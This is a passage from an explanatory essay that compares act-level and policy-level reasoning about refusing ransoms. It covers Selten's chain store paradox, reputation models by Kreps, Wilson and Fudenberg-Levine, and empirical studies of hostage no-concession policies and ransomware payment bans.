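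Where no rule is common yet, the same calculation favours whoever is first to become known for insisting on one. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this contest because they don't require a shared standard of fairness. However, they only make a clash less harmful, so the man and woman would still have to divide the $100.

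## Does reputation already do the work in repeated dealings?

An agent can want a reputation for insisting on a rule without ever ranking policies from an earlier standpoint. Most bargainers will deal with the same people again, or with others who hear how the last dispute ended. An act-level reasoner may therefore refuse to pay a ransom today simply because she expects paying to leave her worse off later. If she refuses whenever refusing would be a good policy, then in most real disputes policy-level reasoning only gives a different explanation of the same behaviour.

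### When one refusal pays for itself

Take the company that faces a $1,000 ransom and would lose $10,000 by refusing, and suppose that the same criminals return every year. If it pays, they demand $1,000 again the next year. If it refuses once, they give up on it for good. Let the discount factor δ be what a dollar next year is worth to the company today. Paying every year then costs

$1,000 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = $1,000 / (1 − δ)

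This is more than $10,000 when δ is above 0.9. For a ransom r and a loss L, the limit is 1 − r/L.

The discount factor δ also has to account for the chance that no further demand will come. If the company values next year's money 5% less than today's and expects another demand with 90% probability, δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the company should pay.

The company makes this calculation after finding the ransom note. It takes the note as given and refuses because refusing is the best act now, so it doesn't need to reason from an earlier standpoint. Its refusal is also subgame perfect in Selten's sense, because if the criminals came back anyway, the company would make the same calculation and refuse again.

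The limit rises if the criminals learn slowly. If they need three refusals before they give up, δ has to be above about 0.965. If ten groups take turns and each believes only what it has seen for itself, the company has to refuse all ten, and δ has to be above about 0.99.

### Twenty towns and a last one

Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that this reasoning can fail when everyone knows which round is the last. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If one opens, the store can start a price war or share the market.

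| In each town | Competitor gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

The reason to fight early on is to frighten off later competitors. In town 20 there are none left, so the store shares, and the competitor there enters whatever happened before. Fighting in town 19 therefore can't protect town 20, so the store shares in town 19 too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. The store shares everywhere and gets 40, when it could have had 100 if every competitor had stayed out.

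Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but wrote that, in the store's place, he would fight anyway and expect it to work.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, offered a way out in 1982. They supposed that competitors aren't quite sure what kind of store they face. A few stores might always fight, perhaps because their owners enjoy it. An ordinary store can then gain by imitating them. With Selten's payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's version works like this:

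1. In the last town, an ordinary store shares. A competitor gains 1 by entering if the store shares and loses 1 if it fights, so he stays out only if he thinks it more than 50% likely that this store always fights.
2. One town earlier, an ordinary store may fight to look like one that always does. If ordinary stores fought every time, a fight would prove nothing. They fight just often enough that a competitor who has seen a fight thinks it 50% likely that the store always fights. The total chance of a fight is then twice the chance that the store is of that kind, so the competitor stays out if he puts the latter above 25%.
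3. Each further town halves the figure. With seven towns left it is below 1%, and with 20 left it is about one in a million.

Suppose competitors think that 1% of stores always fight. The first 14 competitors stay out, and an ordinary store gets 5 from each of their towns. It can expect an average of 2 from each of the last six towns, which brings its expected total to 82. The table compares this store with one that always fights.

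| What competitors know | Ordinary store's total | Total for a store that always fights |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of store they face | 40 | 100 |
| Only that 1% of stores always fight | 82 | 81 |

A policy-level store that ranks "always fight" highest belongs in the right-hand column. If competitors can recognise it, its policy is worth 60 more than act-level reasoning. If they can't, the policy is worth slightly less than act-level reasoning, because an ordinary store can imitate it while that is profitable and then stop. Reputation therefore gives an ordinary store most of what the policy would have achieved, but only because competitors believe that some stores aren't ordinary. If everyone knew that every store decided afresh each time, an ordinary store would be back to 40.

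### What a patient player can count on

Kreps and Wilson described one equilibrium, but in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a guarantee that holds in every Nash equilibrium. If a player is patient enough, and her opponents think there is any chance that she is committed to the action she would most like to commit to, she can expect a payoff nearly as high as if she really were committed to it.

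A version of the ransom case shows why. Each attacker strikes at most once, gaining $1,000 if the company pays and losing $500 if it refuses. He strikes only if he thinks the chance of refusal is at most two thirds. Attackers initially think there is a 1% chance that the company never pays.

Suppose the company refuses every time. Each attacker who strikes had put the chance of refusal at two thirds or less, so each refusal multiplies the probability that the company never pays by at least 1.5. After 11 refusals, that probability is at least 86% and nobody strikes again, so the company suffers at most 11 attacks even in the worst equilibrium for it. If it values a dollar next period at 99.9 cents now, its average loss per period is at most about $109, compared with $1,000 if it paid in every period.

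The guarantee holds only if every attacker knows what happened to all the earlier ones and has no future dealings of his own to protect. The attackers must also think from the start that there is some chance the company is a committed refuser, since no number of refusals can raise a probability of zero.

The condition about the attackers' future is the hardest to meet in negotiation. A union and an employer both expect to bargain again, so each has a reason to look stubborn. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled two such bargainers in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Each might be someone who never lowers her demand, and those who would lower it pretend they wouldn't. The result is a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give way while the value of a deal shrinks. Reputation then recreates the standoff in Chicken, except that the losses build up gradually instead of coming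 from a single crash.

### Many customs can last

Even without committed types, repetition allows far more outcomes than a single encounter does. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Tennenholtz's result about programs that read each other's code is similar, but in a repeated game the players respond to each other's past acts instead.

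In the ransom case, suppose the custom is that the criminals ask for $400 a year, and the company pays that much but refuses anything higher. The company has no reason to refuse the $400, because the criminals would ignore the refusal and ask again. If they ask for $1,000, and paying would make that the new custom, the company does better to refuse as long as δ is above about 0.94. A custom of no demands or a custom of $1,000 can last in much the same way.

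A company that reasons act by act can therefore be rational under any of these customs, so its reasoning doesn't determine which one develops. Policy-level reasoning doesn't determine this either when the criminals are also patient, because "never pay" is the best policy against criminals who will give up but a poor one against criminals who have resolved not to.

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

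Some governments have followed a declared policy of refusing hostage-takers' demands for decades. The United States adopted its policy in March 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum seized two American diplomats and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing this, the terrorists murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official.

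In 2016, Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler tested whether such a policy deters kidnappers. They compared the monthly rates at which terrorists took hostages from three groups of countries, using a statistical model to detect when a rate changed. They also recorded how often the kidnappers won concessions, whoever made them.

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
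|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union countries | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two groups overlap. Brandt, George and Sandler found that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in the later period, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. They concluded that the United States and Britain, by keeping to their policy, had avoided an 87% rise in the median rate at which terrorists kidnapped their citizens. This conclusion depends heavily on the model because it concerns kidnappings that didn't happen.

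Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage cases for the RAND Corporation since 1972, is more sceptical that refusing concessions deters kidnapping. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, counted 356 American victims between 1970 and 2016 in a University of Maryland database, compared with 149 cases involving British citizens, 143 involving French and 108 involving German. The United States and Britain, which had the highest counts, also had the clearest policies of refusal. RAND studies in the 1970s had found little connection between a government's policy and later kidnappings. Brazil made concessions and Uruguay refused, but kidnappings had fallen in both by the mid-1970s. Jenkins attributes this mostly to the destruction of the groups responsible.

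New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* likewise found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken since 2001. Kidnappers took 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, mainly in unstable places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. These counts don't adjust for how many citizens each country has in dangerous places, or for how much the kidnappers hate its government. They show that refusing to pay doesn't make a country's citizens safe, which Brandt, George and Sandler accept, but they can't show that paying would have left the count unchanged.

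Both kinds of study could also be right if kidnappers learn that Westerners are profitable but don't distinguish among nationalities. Kidnappers often take whoever is within reach, and criminal gangs sell captives on to terrorists. Paying a ransom for a German would then endanger Americans too, and an American refusal to pay would protect Germans almost as much as Americans. Successes would encourage more kidnapping, as Brandt, George and Sandler found, but nationality would explain little about who is kidnapped.

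Kidnappers who did want to distinguish between hostages by nationality would find it hard to learn the difference from outcomes. Since 2001, they have won concessions in about one case in ten for Americans and one in four for citizens of the countries that reportedly pay. They would need to see roughly 130 cases of each kind to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Kidnappers took an average of eight Americans a year, so this would take about 16 years. They could learn a government's policy faster from its declarations, but governments don't always keep to them. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and Lebanese groups seized more people while hostages were being released.

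Jenkins also notes that many kidnappers have no reason to care about the policy. He attributes 118 of the 356 American cases to unknown perpetrators, who mostly seem to have been criminals after cash and wouldn't mind whether a government or a family paid. Other kidnappers want publicity or a shield against bombing, which they get without any concession. The American government doesn't stop families from paying, and this makes sense for both. A family is in its last round because it will almost certainly never face another kidnapper, while the government expects to face many more.

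Because of that division, refusing to concede can divert kidnappers to other targets instead of deterring them. When Argentina's government refused to concede, guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead, and the ransoms they demanded rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's experience was closer to the simple repeated game. Its government released 15 prisoners for an ambassador kidnapped in 1969, 40 for another in June 1970 and eventually 70 for a third that December.

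Refusing to pay can also get hostages killed, which the repeated-ransom sum leaves out. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Suppose that paying would cause 87% more kidnappings and that captors would then kill 12% of the victims. For every 100 kidnappings under a policy of refusal, there would be 187 under a policy of paying, with about 22 deaths. Refusal would therefore save hostages' lives only if captors killed fewer than 22 of the 100 hostages taken under that policy. The actual rate for Americans is more than twice that, though nobody knows how much of it is due to the policy and how much to hatred of the United States. This comparison leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransoms.

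### Companies that refuse to pay for their data

Research on ransomware provides more evidence about who pays than about whether refusal deters anyone. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) analysed 481 attacks known to the Dutch police or to a Dutch company that helps victims respond. GÉANT's *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims* summarises their main results. Victims with backups they could restore were 27.4 times less likely to pay. Insured victims paid 2.8 times as much, and victims whose data the attackers had also copied paid 5.5 times as much, but neither group paid more often. Computer Weekly later reported that Meurs's research showed insured companies paying 2.7 times as often, so it is uncertain whether insurance makes victims more likely to pay.

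Backups matter most here, because a company that can restore its files loses little by refusing and would refuse even if it expected never to hear from a criminal again. In the repeated-ransom calculation, a backup that cuts the loss from $10,000 to $2,000 lowers the limit on δ from 0.9 to 0.5, and one that cuts it below $1,000 removes the need for reputation. An attacker who hears that a company refused should therefore suspect good backups before resolve. Good backups are still a reason to leave the company alone, but he can't infer from the refusal what the company would do if he destroyed them first.

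Meurs told Computer Weekly that attackers also often search a victim's network for its insurance policy and set their demands accordingly. What they find may outweigh the victim's reputation for refusing to pay.

A larger obstacle is that one company's refusal mostly benefits others. Suppose 100 similar companies face attackers who can't tell them apart, and each refusal discourages 20 future demands of $1,000. A refusal then saves the group $20,000, but the refusing company's share of that is only $200. Refusing costs it $9,000 more than paying, so it pays. Dey and Lahiri (2025), in *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, modelled this spillover over many periods. They found that taxes or subsidies can correct it if attackers don't adapt. If attackers adapt, these measures may make victims more willing to pay, and banning payment may be the only remedy.

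Reputation can't help the individual company here, but the idea that similar reasoners' choices change together might. A functional decision theorist would refuse if she thought that more than 45 of the 100 companies, including her own, would decide as she did, since 45 refusals save each company $9,000. She would need good evidence that the others reason as she does. A ban produces the same refusals without requiring that belief.

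Several governments have tried or proposed a ban on ransom payments. StateScoop reported that by 2022 North Carolina had banned payment throughout its public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida had exempted educational institutions. Officials in North Carolina told The Record that the law would discourage attackers from seeking payment from public bodies there. In January 2025, the British Home Office consulted on a ban covering the public sector and critical infrastructure. Meurs thinks a ban would probably do society more harm than good. Whether he is right depends on how many attackers check the law before they strike, because a hospital forbidden to pay gains nothing from the ban if its attacker hasn't heard of it.

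### Where the two kinds of reasoning part

Act-level and policy-level reasoning mostly lead to the same refusals when an agent is patient and everyone can see her conduct. They also lead to the same choice when an attacker neither forecasts nor learns. Neither a policy nor a reputation can influence him, so an agent using either kind of reasoning pays if that is cheaper than refusing. The two kinds of reasoning lead to different choices when an agent's conduct can no longer affect how others treat her later.

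A company that will close next month has no later demands to discourage. If it reasons about acts, it pays its final ransom and saves $9,000. Attackers who know this will wait until it is about to close. A company that reasons about policies refuses even in its last month, so attackers who can tell don't target it then. Gauthier's farmer was in the same position as the closing company when he planned to retire to Florida, as is a politician in her last term. But Kreps and Wilson's calculation applies here too. If attackers can't tell which companies would refuse in their final month, refusing doesn't protect the policy-level company and loses it $9,000.

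Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose a company with a discount factor of 0.95 has a reputation for refusing, and a criminal offers to keep its payment quiet. If the payment leaked, later demands would cost the company $19,000 in today's money. Paying quietly is the better act if the chance of a leak is below 9/19, or about 47%, even though the company would refuse in public. A company that reasons about policies also considers whether attackers foresee quiet payments, because attackers who do will keep making quiet offers. It therefore needs opponents who can forecast what it does in private, and they have even less evidence about that than about what it does in public.

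Some threats are so large that carrying them out would end all later dealings. If refusing a ransom would bankrupt a company, it can't benefit from the reputation it earns by refusing, so refusing isn't worthwhile in the repeated-ransom calculation at any discount factor. The same problem arises with retaliation after an all-out nuclear attack, the case that troubled Kavka, because the retaliating government may not survive to benefit from having shown resolve.

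A government also can't easily prove its resolve in smaller crises. When many disputes lie ahead, an act-level government stands firm in a minor one for the sake of later ones, just as a policy-level government would. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary store with many towns left fights any competitor who enters, so later competitors can't learn from a fight there what the store would do in the last town. Similarly, a rival who has watched a government hold firm for 30 years has learned that it values its reputation, but not what it would do once that reputation was no longer useful.
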